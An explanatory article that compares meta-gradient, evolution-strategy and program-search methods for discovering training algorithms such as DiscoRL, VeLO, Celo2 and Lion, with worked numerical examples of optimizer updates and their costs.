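# Program search and meta-gradients as rival ways to discover training algorithms

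## What is a training algorithm, and in what ways can a machine search for one?

A training algorithm is the procedure that uses data or experience to change a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. Its core is the update rule, a formula or function that uses the latest evidence about the model's errors to compute the next change to each weight. People designed almost all the training algorithms in use today through theory, intuition and long trial and error. But a computer can also search for an update rule by varying it and scoring the results, and researchers have used this approach since the early 1990s. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) cites two kinds of early work. Chalmers (1991) adjusted the numerical coefficients of a learning rule until it worked well. Bengio and colleagues (1994) evolved an equation to serve as the learning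 rule for a network of four neurons.

### One step of training

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its loss, which measures its error, is (w − 3)². The best weight is 3. Training starts at w = 1, where the loss is 4. The gradient is the slope of the loss, 2(w − 3), which is −4 at w = 1. The minus sign means that raising the weight slightly will lower the loss.

An optimizer is an update rule that works from gradients of a loss. The simplest is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, which moves the weight against the gradient and in proportion to it:

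w ← w − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. The method is called "stochastic" because each gradient normally comes from a small random batch of the data, so it is a noisy estimate of the true slope.

Adam, the optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, remembers past gradients. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of the squared gradient. With the default settings, each step updates them like this:

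m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

Both averages start at zero, so after one step they are still far too close to zero: m is −0.4 and v is 0.016. Adam corrects for this by dividing them by 0.1 and 0.001, giving −4 and 16. (These divisors approach 1 as training goes on.) It then divides the first by the square root of the second, −4 / 4 = −1, multiplies the result by the learning rate, and subtracts that from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes from 1 to 1.1. The usual default learning rate is 0.001.

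Adam's step is shorter here, but more importantly, it is unaffected by the scale of the loss and depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Multiplying the loss by 100 leaves the best weight unchanged but makes the gradient −400. SGD then moves the weight to 41, while Adam still moves it to 1.1 because the factor of 100 cancels in the division. If, with the original loss, the second batch gives a gradient of +4, SGD undoes its first step and goes from 1.4 back to 1.0. In Adam's average the two opposed gradients nearly cancel, so the weight falls only from 1.1 to about 1.095.

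According to *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, remains the reference optimizer for large language models. AdamW needs a lot of memory. Its two averages alone take up about 8 gigabytes for a model with a billion weights. Going back to SGD is not an option for such models, because training with SGD collapsed on the language model when *Evolution of Optimization Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 optimizers. A better rule could therefore save memory and speed up training.

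### The inner loop and the outer loop

SGD and Adam are each a function U that takes the gradient, and perhaps some stored state, and returns the amount to subtract from the weight. In SGD, U has one adjustable number, the learning rate. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) starts from this view of optimizers, replaces U with a neural network that has a great many adjustable numbers, and then searches for good values.

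Any such search has an inner loop that trains a model with a given algorithm and an outer loop that changes the algorithm according to how well the training went. In the simplest case, the search looks only for SGD's learning rate, and the inner loop is the single step worked out above. A learning rate of 0.1 gives a final loss of 2.56. Raising it to 0.2 takes the weight to 1.8 and lowers the final loss to 1.44, so the outer loop selects 0.2.

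Real inner loops run for thousands of steps, and scoring each candidate algorithm takes a whole training run. Researchers therefore score candidates on proxy tasks, which are small, fast training jobs that stand in for the large job that matters. In the search that produced the optimizer Lion, described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used proxies that finished within 20 minutes on one chip, while the target jobs could be more than 10,000 times larger. An algorithm that beats its rivals on the proxy may lose to them on the target. Researchers say that an algorithm transfers if it keeps its advantage on tasks, architectures or scales that weren't used to find it.

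### How to write a rule down, and how to improve it

Anyone who sets up such a search must make two choices, which people often confuse. The first is how to represent the rule. A black-box rule consists of the weights of a neural network, so people can inspect the numbers but have no formula to read. A symbolic rule is a formula or short program, such as SGD or Adam. Chen and colleagues argue for the symbolic form partly on the ground that programs are easier to analyse and apply to new tasks.

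The other choice is how to improve a candidate algorithm. One option is differentiation, which computes how the result of the inner loop would change with each number in the algorithm. The result is called a meta-gradient. In the one-step example, it is a single slope. At a learning rate of 0.1, the final loss falls by 12.8 per unit of learning rate, so the outer loop should raise the learning rate. In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues used meta-gradients to find DiscoRL, a black-box rule for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The same technique can tune a written formula. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes how Xu and colleagues used it to adjust the discount factor, the number in a standard update that sets how much later rewards count.

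Evolution strategies estimate the same slope without calculus. They change the numbers at random, run the inner loop for each variant and compare the scores. For example, learning rates of 0.09 and 0.11 give final losses of 2.69 and 2.43, and dividing the difference by 0.02 gives about 12.8, as before. This kind of search produced VeLO, a black-box optimizer.

Both methods need numbers that can be changed slightly. A program's constants can be changed this way, but there is no halfway point between operations such as multiplication and square root. Random mutation avoids this problem by inserting, deleting or altering a line of the program, running the result, and then mutating the programs that score well. AutoML-Zero used this approach, and the Lion optimizer was found with it. A language model can also write the edits instead of leaving them to chance. In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues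 (2026) had language-model agents propose optimizers in a small purpose-built programming language, and arrived at one they call RS-MR. Language models are appealing because they need fewer candidates, usually tens compared with thousands for symbolic evolution, according to Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* People can also devise training algorithms themselves, as they did with Adam.

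| How candidates improve | Rule held in network weights (black-box) | Rule written as a formula or program (symbolic) |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | DiscoRL, from Oh and colleagues | Discount factor tuned by meta-gradient, from Xu and colleagues |
| Evolution strategies | VeLO, from Metz and colleagues | – |
| Random mutation and selection | – | Lion, from Chen and colleagues |
| Language-model proposals | – | RS-MR, from Li and colleagues |
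| Human thought | – | Adam, from Kingma and Ba |

Methods on both sides of this table are called "evolutionary". VeLO's evolution strategies adjust the numbers inside a network using what amounts to an estimated gradient, so VeLO has more in common with DiscoRL than with Lion, whose evolutionary search rewrote lines of code. An "evolved" algorithm therefore may or may not be one a person can read.

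Some of the blank cells describe methods that are possible. Evolution strategies, for example, could tune the constants in a formula. A rule can also move from one column to another. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* first learned a black-box component for a reinforcement-learning algorithm, then studied its behaviour and used the findings to write a closed-form rule by hand.

### Rule, recipe or implementation

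When a search makes training faster, it may have found a new learning rule, training recipe or implementation. Going from SGD to Adam changes the rule. Keeping SGD but raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2, or lowering it gradually during training, changes the recipe, which consists of schedules and hyperparameters (the settings fixed before training starts). A new implementation would compute the same new weight, 1.4, in less time.

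A training recipe includes more than its update formula. Ranganath points out that the update rule for AdamW leaves much of a practical training run unspecified: how the learning rate warms up and decays, how quickly the running averages discount older gradients, which weights are exempt from weight decay, and at what size to cap gradients.

The best evidence on how much each part contributes comes from AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long a training algorithm takes to reach a set target on each of nine jobs, using fixed hardware. In its self-tuning track, an entrant must use one configuration for all nine. A score of 1.0 means the fastest time on every job. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) compared two entries that both ran Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that treats each matrix of weights as a unit. One scored 0.28 and the other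 0.42, an increase of almost half with no change to the update rule. Moving from one software framework to another accounted for 0.012 of the difference. Dividing Muon's matrix arithmetic among the processors, where the slower entry had repeated all of it on each one, added 0.017. New hyperparameters added 0.109, nearly four fifths of the total. These shares depend somewhat on the order of the changes, since dividing the arithmetic added 0.040 when the better hyperparameters were already in place.

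The runner-up on the same leaderboard was an entry for AdEMAMix, an optimizer that adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. The entrants set that average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the jobs last between 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so it hardly switched on. The entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW, though anyone who read only its name would have credited the slow average for its result. Another entry that did use the slow average came twelfth of thirteen.

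Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a system in which language models propose edits to code, improved the implementation of Gemini's training without changing how Gemini learns. It found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in the models. That operation ran 23% faster and Gemini's training time fell by 1%, which saves a good deal of money at Google's scale.

The kinds of discovery also differ in how well they carry over to other settings. Good recipes tend to suit particular jobs. When Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 configurations of Muon, the best single one reached only 47% of the score possible with separate tuning for each job. Gains in implementation depend on the hardware and the shape of the model, and dividing up Muon's arithmetic helped greatly in translation but made almost no difference in language modelling. A new learning rule has the best prospect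 of wide use, but it is also the hardest to establish, because a fair comparison must give the old rule an equally good recipe. Ranganath warns that a poorly tuned AdamW can make almost any new rule look impressive. It therefore helps to know exactly what changed in any claimed discovery and how much tuning the losing method received.

Some searches deliberately cover both the update rule and the training recipe. VeLO's network takes the fraction of training already completed as one of its inputs, so it can learn a schedule as part of the rule. The mutations that led to Lion changed the constants for the learning rate and weight shrinkage as well as the formula. In both cases, it takes further experiments to tell whether the rule or the recipe is responsible for the results.

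How well machines can search for training algorithms bears on the pace of AI progress in general. One argument for expecting a slowdown, the complexity brake, holds that each advance in an intelligent system requires understanding something more complex than the last. Search by score might avoid this problem, because an outer loop needs only a number to improve and can keep changes that nobody can explain. If this works for finding learning algorithms, progress may not have to wait for human understanding. Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may come to lead the design of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and Google DeepMind, in *AlphaEvolve* (2026), expects the next breakthroughs to come from algorithms that optimize themselves. People still design most optimizers, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, including AdamW, the standard one for language models. If that changed, the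 choice between the two columns of the table would matter most, because people can at least study the text of a winning program, while a winning network would give them only its weights and scores to examine.

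## How do gradients through training discover a learning rule?

A meta-gradient is the slope of the training result with respect to the numbers in a learning rule. It is hard to compute because training applies the rule many times in a row. Changing the rule alters the first update, which alters the weights used to compute the second update, and so on to the end of the run. The chain rule of calculus accounts for all these effects.

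### The chain rule through three steps

Take the one-weight model again, with loss (w − 3)², a starting weight of 1 and SGD with a learning rate a of 0.1. This time the inner loop runs for three steps:

w₁ = w₀ − a g₀

w₂ = w₁ − a g₁

w₃ = w₂ − a g₂

Here g₀ is the gradient at w₀, and so on. The weight moves from 1 to 1.4, 1.72 and 1.976. The gradient shrinks in magnitude from −4 to −3.2, −2.56 and −2.048, and the loss falls from 4 to about 1.05.

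The outer loop needs to know how that final loss depends on a. The starting weight doesn't depend on a at all, so the effect on w₁ is simple:

dw₁/da = −g₀ = 4

In the second step, a matters in two ways. It multiplies g₁ directly, and it has already moved w₁, which shifts both the point where the step starts and the gradient there. The gradient 2(w − 3) rises by 2 for each unit of w, so any shift in w₁ reaches w₂ multiplied by 1 − 2a, or 0.8. The third step works the same way:

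dw₂/da = 0.8 × 4 + 3.2 = 6.4

dw₃/da = 0.8 × 6.4 + 2.56 = 7.68

The final loss changes by −2.048 for each unit of w₃, so the meta-gradient is −2.048 × 7.68, or about −15.7. The minus sign means that a higher learning rate would give a lower final loss. If the outer loop multiplies the meta-gradient by 0.01 and subtracts the result from a, the learning rate rises from 0.1 to 0.257. A fresh three-step run then ends with a loss of 0.05 instead of 1.05.

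*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula for any number of steps and weights. Each step contributes its own gradient, multiplied by a factor of (1 − a × curvature) for every later step. The curvature is 2 in the example, but in a model with many weights it is a matrix, the Hessian, which records how each weight's gradient changes when any weight changes.

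The same calculation works for rules other than SGD. If a neural network computes the updates, its weights take the place of a, and the chain rule gives a slope for each weight. The outer loop adjusts all the weights at once, runs more training and repeats. In this way, a network whose random initial weights produce useless updates can gradually become a learning rule.

### Memory

The calculation above carried one extra number, dw/da, forward from step to step, which takes little computation when the rule has one learning rate. A rule stored in a neural network may have as many adjustable numbers as the model it trains, and carrying a derivative for each would multiply the computation needed for training. Software therefore runs the inner loop to the end and then works backward from the final loss, as ordinary backpropagation works backward through a network's layers. One backward pass gives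 the slope for every number in the rule, but the computer has to store what happened at every step. Researchers call this chain of training steps an unroll.

Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) work out how much memory it takes to backpropagate through T training steps in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*. The simplest implementation stores everything from each step, including the activations (the intermediate values inside the network), so its memory use grows in proportion to T. A standard remedy called checkpointing saves only the weights and optimizer state at each step and recomputes the activations when the backward pass needs them. Memory use still grows with T, because each step adds another snapshot. For a model with a billion weights, the weights and Adam's two averages take about 12 gigabytes, so a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold snapshots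 from at most six steps.

Kemaev and colleagues, all of whom also worked on DiscoRL, reduced the rest of the memory. The meta-gradient contains products of the Hessian with a vector. Because the Hessian is symmetric, a program can compute these products in a different order, without storing the intermediate results of the inner backward pass. This cut the memory for activations by about 75% in most of their test configurations and by 90% or more for the largest models, which had up to 16 billion parameters. It also shortened outer steps by a median of 12%. The technique allows much larger inner models, but it helps less with longer unrolls because the snapshots still take up memory. The main benchmarks used only two, four or eight inner steps.

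### Why short unrolls mislead

Researchers can backpropagate through complete training runs if the runs are small. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020) trained each of its optimizers this way, using 5,000 outer steps with 32 runs per step, or 160,000 complete training runs. Most researchers instead use truncation, which means they cut a long run into windows, compute a meta-gradient inside each window, and ignore any effect that crosses from one window to the next.

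This saves time and memory, but it favours rules that give quick results. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is ½x² + 0.005y², which is a hundred times more curved along x than along y. Training has already brought x to its best value, 0, but y is still at 10, so the loss is 0.5. Random batches add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the gradient for x. In a single SGD step with learning rate a, the noise pushes x away from 0, which adds 0.5a² to the loss on average, and y moves toward 0, which removes about 0.01a. The best learning rate for that one step is therefore 0.01.

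Over a longer run, a learning rate of 0.01 is far too low. The weight y hardly moves, and the loss is still about 0.41 after 1,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.5, y gets almost all the way to 0 in the same time, though x jitters enough to keep the loss near 0.17. Lowering the learning rate at the end then removes most of the jitter.

Wu, Ren and colleagues analysed this effect on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 dimensions in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018). They proved that looking one step ahead is harmless if the gradients have no noise, or if the curvature and noise are the same in every direction. Training a neural network usually satisfies neither condition. In their experiments on standard image datasets, meta-gradients through 100 steps produced learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude.

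A truncated meta-gradient can make training worse, as Metz and colleagues found in 2018 when they used one to tune Adam's learning rate for a small network that classified handwritten digits over 10,000 steps. The learning rate started at 0.001, close to the best value, but with short windows the outer loop steadily lowered it and the results got worse. Early in a run, raising the learning rate helps a lot, while later on, lowering it helps slightly. A run cut into short windows has many late windows, and the sum of their meta-gradients pointed away from the true one. Windows of 1,000 steps or more largely fixed the problem.

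### Why long unrolls break down

Lengthening the window brings a different problem, because the meta-gradient can become extremely large. In the one-weight example, each step multiplies a shift in the weight by 0.8. If the learning rate is 1.1 instead of 0.1, the multiplier is −1.2, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away. The meta-gradient is then 19.2 after one step and about 9 × 10¹⁸ after 100.

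In that case the loss explodes as well, which is easy to notice. Some training runs are harder to deal with because they finish normally but their outcome depends erratically on the rule. Metz and colleagues give an example with a single weight and a loss that has two valleys. With low momentum (a setting for how strongly past gradients carry over into the next step), the weight settles in the nearer valley. With more momentum it rolls into the deeper one, and with still more it swings between the two before settling. After many steps, a tiny change in momentum can decide which valley the weight ends up in, so the final loss jumps almost discontinuously as momentum varies, and its slope with respect to momentum is enormous near each jump. Real networks behave similarly. When the same researchers trained a small network with Adam for 40 steps, using learning rates that differed by at most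 about 1% and keeping all randomness fixed, the runs began together but ended with drastically different weights.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, traced this behaviour to chaos, in which small disturbances grow exponentially. They found it in simulations of robots and materials as well as in learned optimizers. Applying the chain rule through T steps multiplies T matrices, each describing how the state after a step responds to the state before it. If these matrices typically enlarge a disturbance in some direction, their product grows exponentially with T.

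In one experiment, a learned optimizer trained a small digit classifier on a fixed batch of data. When training lasted only a few steps, the average loss during the run varied smoothly with the optimizer's weights. In longer runs, parts of the loss curve became jagged, and the variance of the meta-gradient grew exponentially at some settings. The researchers plotted the loss along one of ten candidate directions in the space of the optimizer's weights, which they chose because it showed the instability well. Many other random directions were flat. An outer loop can therefore run smoothly for a while before it reaches a region where its meta-gradients are useless.

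The derivative is correct even in such a region, but it reflects slopes at too small a scale to guide a search. For example, the function (x/10)² + 0.1 sin(100x) is a wide bowl with a fine ripple on its surface. Near x = 5, the bowl's slope is about 0.1, which is what a search needs, while the ripple's slope ranges from −10 to 10. The exact derivative therefore comes almost entirely from the ripple. Comparing heights at points some distance apart would reveal the bowl.

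Reinforcement learning researchers mostly still differentiate through training and accept being limited to short windows of it. Researchers working on optimizers have largely stopped doing this and instead compare the results of whole runs or long segments.

### Learned Policy Gradient

In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Most standard algorithms also have the agent learn a value function, which predicts the total future reward from a given situation. The agent can improve this prediction before it knows the outcome by comparing it with the prediction it makes a moment later, a technique called bootstrapping. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* tested whether meta-gradients could find substitutes for value functions and bootstrapping, both of which were designed by people.

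The resulting rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), requires the agent to produce a policy and a list of 30 numbers with no preassigned meaning. LPG is an LSTM, a neural network with a memory that processes a sequence one item at a time. It runs backward over the agent's recent experience, so that later events can affect the updates for earlier ones. At each step, its inputs are the reward, whether the episode has ended, the discount factor, the probability the agent gave to the action it took, and the 30 numbers before and after that action. It outputs a number that raises or lowers the probability of the action, and a target for the 30 numbers. The same rule can be applied to any game because its inputs don't include the observations or which action the agent took.

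The outer loop trained many agents at once, each in its own environment, and adjusted LPG to increase their rewards. Because memory was limited, the researchers truncated the gradient calculation after a few agent updates. Each update covered 20 time steps, while episodes could last 2,000. The rule could therefore do well only if the 30 numbers came to carry information about the more distant future.

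The outer loop was unstable at first, partly because environments that suited different learning rates produced conflicting meta-gradients. The researchers therefore used a separate procedure to choose each agent's learning rate, based on the agent's rewards at the end of its life. As a side effect, the learning rate, which is the setting most exposed to short-horizon bias, did not depend mainly on a truncated meta-gradient.

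LPG learned from 15 toy environments, mostly small grids with objects to collect, and beat A2C, a standard human-designed algorithm, on most of them. The 30 numbers came to work much like a value function. A small network could recover the true values from them almost as accurately as from a conventional value function. It could also recover values that discounted the future more steeply, which a conventional value function does not contain. When the researchers supplied a conventional value function and let the outer loop discover only the policy update, the resulting rule was much worse.

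They then used LPG, unchanged, to train agents on Atari games, which are far more complex than the grids. The agents outperformed humans on 14 games. Across all the games, LPG performed worse than A2C, but its results improved quickly as the number of toy environments grew. This suggested that a larger and harder set might produce a competitive rule.

### DiscoRL

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that larger experiment, which replaced the toy grids with full Atari games and gave the rule more agent outputs to use. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the article, describes the design. The agent produces a policy π and two sets of predictions without preset meaning. One set, y, depends only on the current situation, and the other, z, also depends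 on the action being considered. The researchers fixed the meaning of two further outputs, the value of each action and an auxiliary prediction about the agent's policy.

A neural network called the meta-network takes in a short stretch of the agent's outputs, rewards and episode endings. Like LPG, it processes them in reverse. It then produces targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ, and the agent changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to them:

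loss = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + auxiliary terms

D measures the distance between a target and an output. The meta-network produces the targets, so it replaces the part of a reinforcement-learning algorithm that defines what the agent should learn. People still chose the form of the loss, the auxiliary terms and the agent's architecture. Producing targets is more flexible than producing a single loss value because a target for one prediction can depend on later predictions, which makes bootstrapping possible.

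The outer loop adjusts the meta-network's weights η to raise J, the reward that agents earn after training with it. If θ stands for an agent's weights, the meta-gradient is

dJ/dη ≈ average of (dθ/dη) × (dJ/dθ)

This has the same form as the toy calculation, where dw₃/da was 7.68 and the slope of the final loss was −2.048. The average is over a large population of agents that share one meta-network, each learning in its own environment. Backpropagation covers a window of agent updates instead of an agent's whole lifetime.

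The first rule, Disco57, came from the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. The discovery run used 128 agents on 1,024 TPU cores (Google's machine-learning chips) for 64 hours. The best rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, roughly as much experience as three ordinary Atari experiments use. Agents trained with Disco57 reached an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) of 13.86, where 1 is human level by the usual Atari convention. No published rule designed by people had scored as high, and Disco57 also needed less running time than MuZero, DeepMind's planning agent.

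That score comes from the games used to discover the rule, so the evidence that Disco57 works elsewhere comes from tests on other benchmarks. Without changing the rule, agents learning with Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and were competitive on Crafter, a survival game. On NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, they would have placed third in a 2021 competition without the specially designed rewards or subtasks that entrants often use. Oh and colleagues report that the rule also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those in the discovery run.

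For the second rule, Disco103, the researchers added the 16 ProcGen games and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark. The gains on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are the fairest evidence, because ProcGen and DMLab-30 were now part of the discovery set. Disco103 reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero's result on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The researchers conclude that more varied environments produce a stronger rule. This comparison alone can't establish that, because the second run also used 206 agents and nearly twice the computing time, but it agrees with the trend in LPG's toy environments.

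*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* also examines what the free predictions had come to represent. They often spike shortly before an important event such as a large reward, and they carry information about the policy's future entropy, meaning how evenly the agent will spread its choices among actions. They also depend on different parts of the screen from those that matter most for the policy and the value function. Disturbing the later predictions substantially changed the current targets, so the rule had developed its own form of bootstrapping.

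LPG's free predictions had mostly rediscovered values, whereas DiscoRL's seem to complement them. One likely reason is that DiscoRL's agents already had a value output, so the free predictions were more useful if they represented something else. These findings describe what the predictions correlate with and show that they matter, but they don't provide a formula that could replace the network. Other researchers can still use the rule, since Google DeepMind released the code and the weights of Disco103.

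The evidence so far comes from games in which the agent picks from a fixed list of actions. Whether the same rules would work for robots, which need continuous movements, is an open question.

### Evolution strategies and VeLO

An optimizer for neural networks typically has to work over thousands of steps, and its effect on the final loss may only become clear at the end. This makes long unrolls hard to avoid, so chaos is a more serious obstacle than it was for DiscoRL. Evolution strategies avoid this obstacle by comparing the scores of finished runs, as in the earlier example with a single learning rate.

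A network has too many weights to vary one at a time, so evolution strategies change them all at once. The outer loop draws a random change ε for the rule's weights φ and runs training twice, with φ + ε and with φ − ε. If L is the resulting loss and σ is the typical size of a change, the estimated slope is

average of ε × [L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)] / (2σ²)

A single pair of runs gives a very rough estimate of the slope, because we can't tell which of the many changes made the difference. Averaging over many pairs cancels the effects of the irrelevant changes and gives the slope of a smoothed version of the loss, in which each point takes the average value of its neighbourhood. On the rippled bowl, this smoothing removes the ripple and leaves the slope of the bowl. The method doesn't need to store past steps, but it needs a great many runs, and more of them as the number of weights in the rule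 grows.

In 2018, Metz and colleagues compared gradient estimates from backpropagation and evolution strategies while training a learned optimizer of about 1,000 weights. Early on, the variance of backpropagation was about five orders of magnitude lower. As the outer loop went on, it climbed until it was some twenty orders of magnitude higher, while the variance of evolution strategies stayed constant. The researchers combined the estimates, giving more weight to whichever was less noisy at the time. The resulting optimizer trained small image classifiers faster than tuned versions of Adam and SGD, even when measured in actual running time.

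VeLO (2022) used only evolution strategies, so it is neither program search nor differentiation through training. Its outer loop follows a gradient, but it estimates that gradient only from scores, which are also the only information program search uses.

Metz and colleagues built VeLO from two networks to keep it fast. The first runs separately for every weight of the model being trained, so it has to be tiny, with only four units in each hidden layer. The second, a much larger LSTM, runs just once for each block of weights, such as a layer's weight matrix, and generates the first network's weights. The LSTM's inputs include the current loss and statistics about the block, so VeLO can adjust its behaviour to the layer and the stage of training.

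VeLO's outer loop minimized the loss at the end of training. This worked better than the usual choice of minimizing the average loss over a run, but every estimate required complete training runs. The tasks covered many kinds of networks, from image classifiers to small language models, and the researchers varied them further by changing details such as numerical precision. They began with short, small tasks and moved on to larger ones. Each update to VeLO used 10,000 to 40,000 tasks, and the whole process ran on 1,000 to 4,000 accelerators for about four weeks. The total was about 4,000 TPU-months, more than twenty times what either DiscoRL run used, even if each TPU counts as a single core.

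VeLO, which needed no tuning, trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. On over 85% of the tasks, it also beat a close relative of AdamW tuned with 1,000 trials per task. The researchers found that it had learned to increase its step sizes early in training and then reduce them, without a programmed schedule.

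VeLO did worse on training jobs unlike those in its outer loop. It fell behind tuned optimizers on models above about 500 million parameters and on runs of more than 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and performed worse than untuned Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent audit, later re-examined the claims about its speed.

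### Cheaper learned optimizers

Much of VeLO's compute went to running every task to completion before each update. Persistent evolution strategies, a newer variant, update the rule after every short segment of a run, typically 50 steps. They avoid the bias of ordinary truncation by keeping a running total of the random changes made to the rule since the run began. The estimate attributes a shift in a late segment's loss to that whole total, so it still includes the later effects of early changes.

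*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) used this method to train an optimizer in 4.5 GPU-hours, compared with 24 for its 2025 predecessor, Celo. The paper estimates that VeLO's outer loop used about ten times as much computation as training GPT-3. Celo2's outer loop used four image-classification tasks with 8 × 8-pixel images and runs of up to 2,000 steps. The optimizer nevertheless trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model stably and reached a lower loss than VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW.

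Celo2 manages this partly by learning only the direction of each update. VeLO and Celo also learned the step size, which doesn't carry over well from tiny tasks to large ones. In Celo2, a fixed calculation sets the update to a standard size, and the user supplies the learning rate and schedule, as with AdamW. The full version also uses Muon's treatment of weight matrices and applies AdamW to one-dimensional blocks of weights. A simpler version without these two parts was stable on a 124-million-parameter language model, but adding either one improved its results, so some of Celo2's success comes from hand-designed methods.

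μLO, introduced by Thérien and colleagues in 2024, takes another approach to the same problem. It combines a learned optimizer with a way of scaling a model's initial weights and updates that helps settings found on a narrow network to work on a wider one.

Even with persistent evolution strategies, most of an outer loop's computation goes to the start of training if every run begins from random weights. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called ELO. After each run, the outer loop saves the model at its lowest loss, the point after which training stalled or diverged, and often starts the next run from there. This could make the outer loop unstable, because a new learned optimizer tends to fail badly from such starting points. The researchers therefore trained the optimizer to imitate AdamW or Muon at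 first, and gradually shifted the objective toward lowering the loss.

An ELO version of Celo2 took less than 7 GPU-hours to train. It beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat AdamW and the original Celo2, but Muon had the lowest loss.

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) reduced the compute to 0.87 GPU-hours by having the network output fewer values. Its optimizer stores averages of past gradients over separate periods, with older periods covering more steps. For each group of up to 256 weights, a network with about 37,000 parameters sets how much each average contributes to the next update and how large that update is. VeLO and Celo2 instead compute a separate update for every weight.

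| Learned optimizer | Cost of the outer loop | Largest model tested | Result on that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO, from Metz and colleagues | About 4,000 TPU-months | 8 billion parameters | Unstable, and worse than untuned Adafactor |
| Celo2, from Moudgil and colleagues | 4.5 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion | Better than tuned AdamW |
| ELO version of Celo2, from Huang and colleagues | Under 7 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion | Better than tuned AdamW, worse than Muon |
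| Gradient-history optimizer, from Choi and colleagues | 0.87 GPU-hours | 110 million | Same loss as Adam |

Choi and colleagues also tested the other learned optimizers on 12 small tasks involving language, images and graphs. Compared with Adam at its default settings, their own optimizer improved results by 5.3% on average, VeLO by 4.5% and μLO by 0.4%, while Celo2 was 6% worse. Celo2 ran with its recommended settings and wasn't tuned for each task. This probably put it at a disadvantage, since it relies on the user to choose a good learning rate. When the researchers tuned the classical optimizers for each task, SGD with momentum came within about 1.5% of their learned optimizer. For language models, their best results also depended on using Adam for the input and output layers.

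Their largest test, on the 110-million-parameter language model BERT-Base, is the least informative. Their optimizer and Adam both finished with a loss of 7.41, whereas Adam had reached 3.7 on a version about 25 times smaller. Neither optimizer seems to have trained the larger model properly, so the tie is little evidence of whether a rule found in under an hour can work at that scale.

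## How did mutation and selection find whole learning algorithms and the Lion optimizer?

Program search changes a program's instructions, whereas VeLO and its less compute-intensive successors adjust the numbers in a network. In AutoML-Zero, the most ambitious attempt, Real and colleagues started from empty programs and mutated them until they could learn. Three of those researchers later joined Chen and colleagues in a search that began with much more human knowledge and produced Lion, an optimizer that competes with AdamW on large models.

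### AutoML-Zero

An AutoML-Zero program has three functions. Setup runs once and can fill memory with starting values, such as random weights. Predict receives the features of one example, such as an image represented as a list of numbers, and must write a prediction to a fixed place in memory. Learn then receives the correct label and can change anything in memory. Training alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples. To score the program, the search runs Predict alone on new examples and takes the median accuracy over several tasks.

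Each function is a list of simple instructions, such as "multiply this number by that vector and store the result here". Real and colleagues allowed 65 operations that students typically learn before calculus: arithmetic, trigonometry, products of vectors and matrices, averages and random numbers. They deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning, so a program that learned by gradient descent would need its own instructions for computing the gradient.

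The search keeps a population of 100 to 1,000 programs and repeats the same cycle:

1. Pick ten programs at random and find the one with the best score.
2. Copy it and mutate the copy.
3. Add the copy to the population and delete the oldest program.

Picking the best of a random group is called tournament selection. Deleting the oldest program rather than the worst prevents any program from surviving for long on one lucky score, so a family of programs lasts only if its newer members also do well. A mutation can insert or delete one instruction, replace every instruction in one of the three functions with random ones, or change one detail of an instruction, such as a constant or the memory address it reads.

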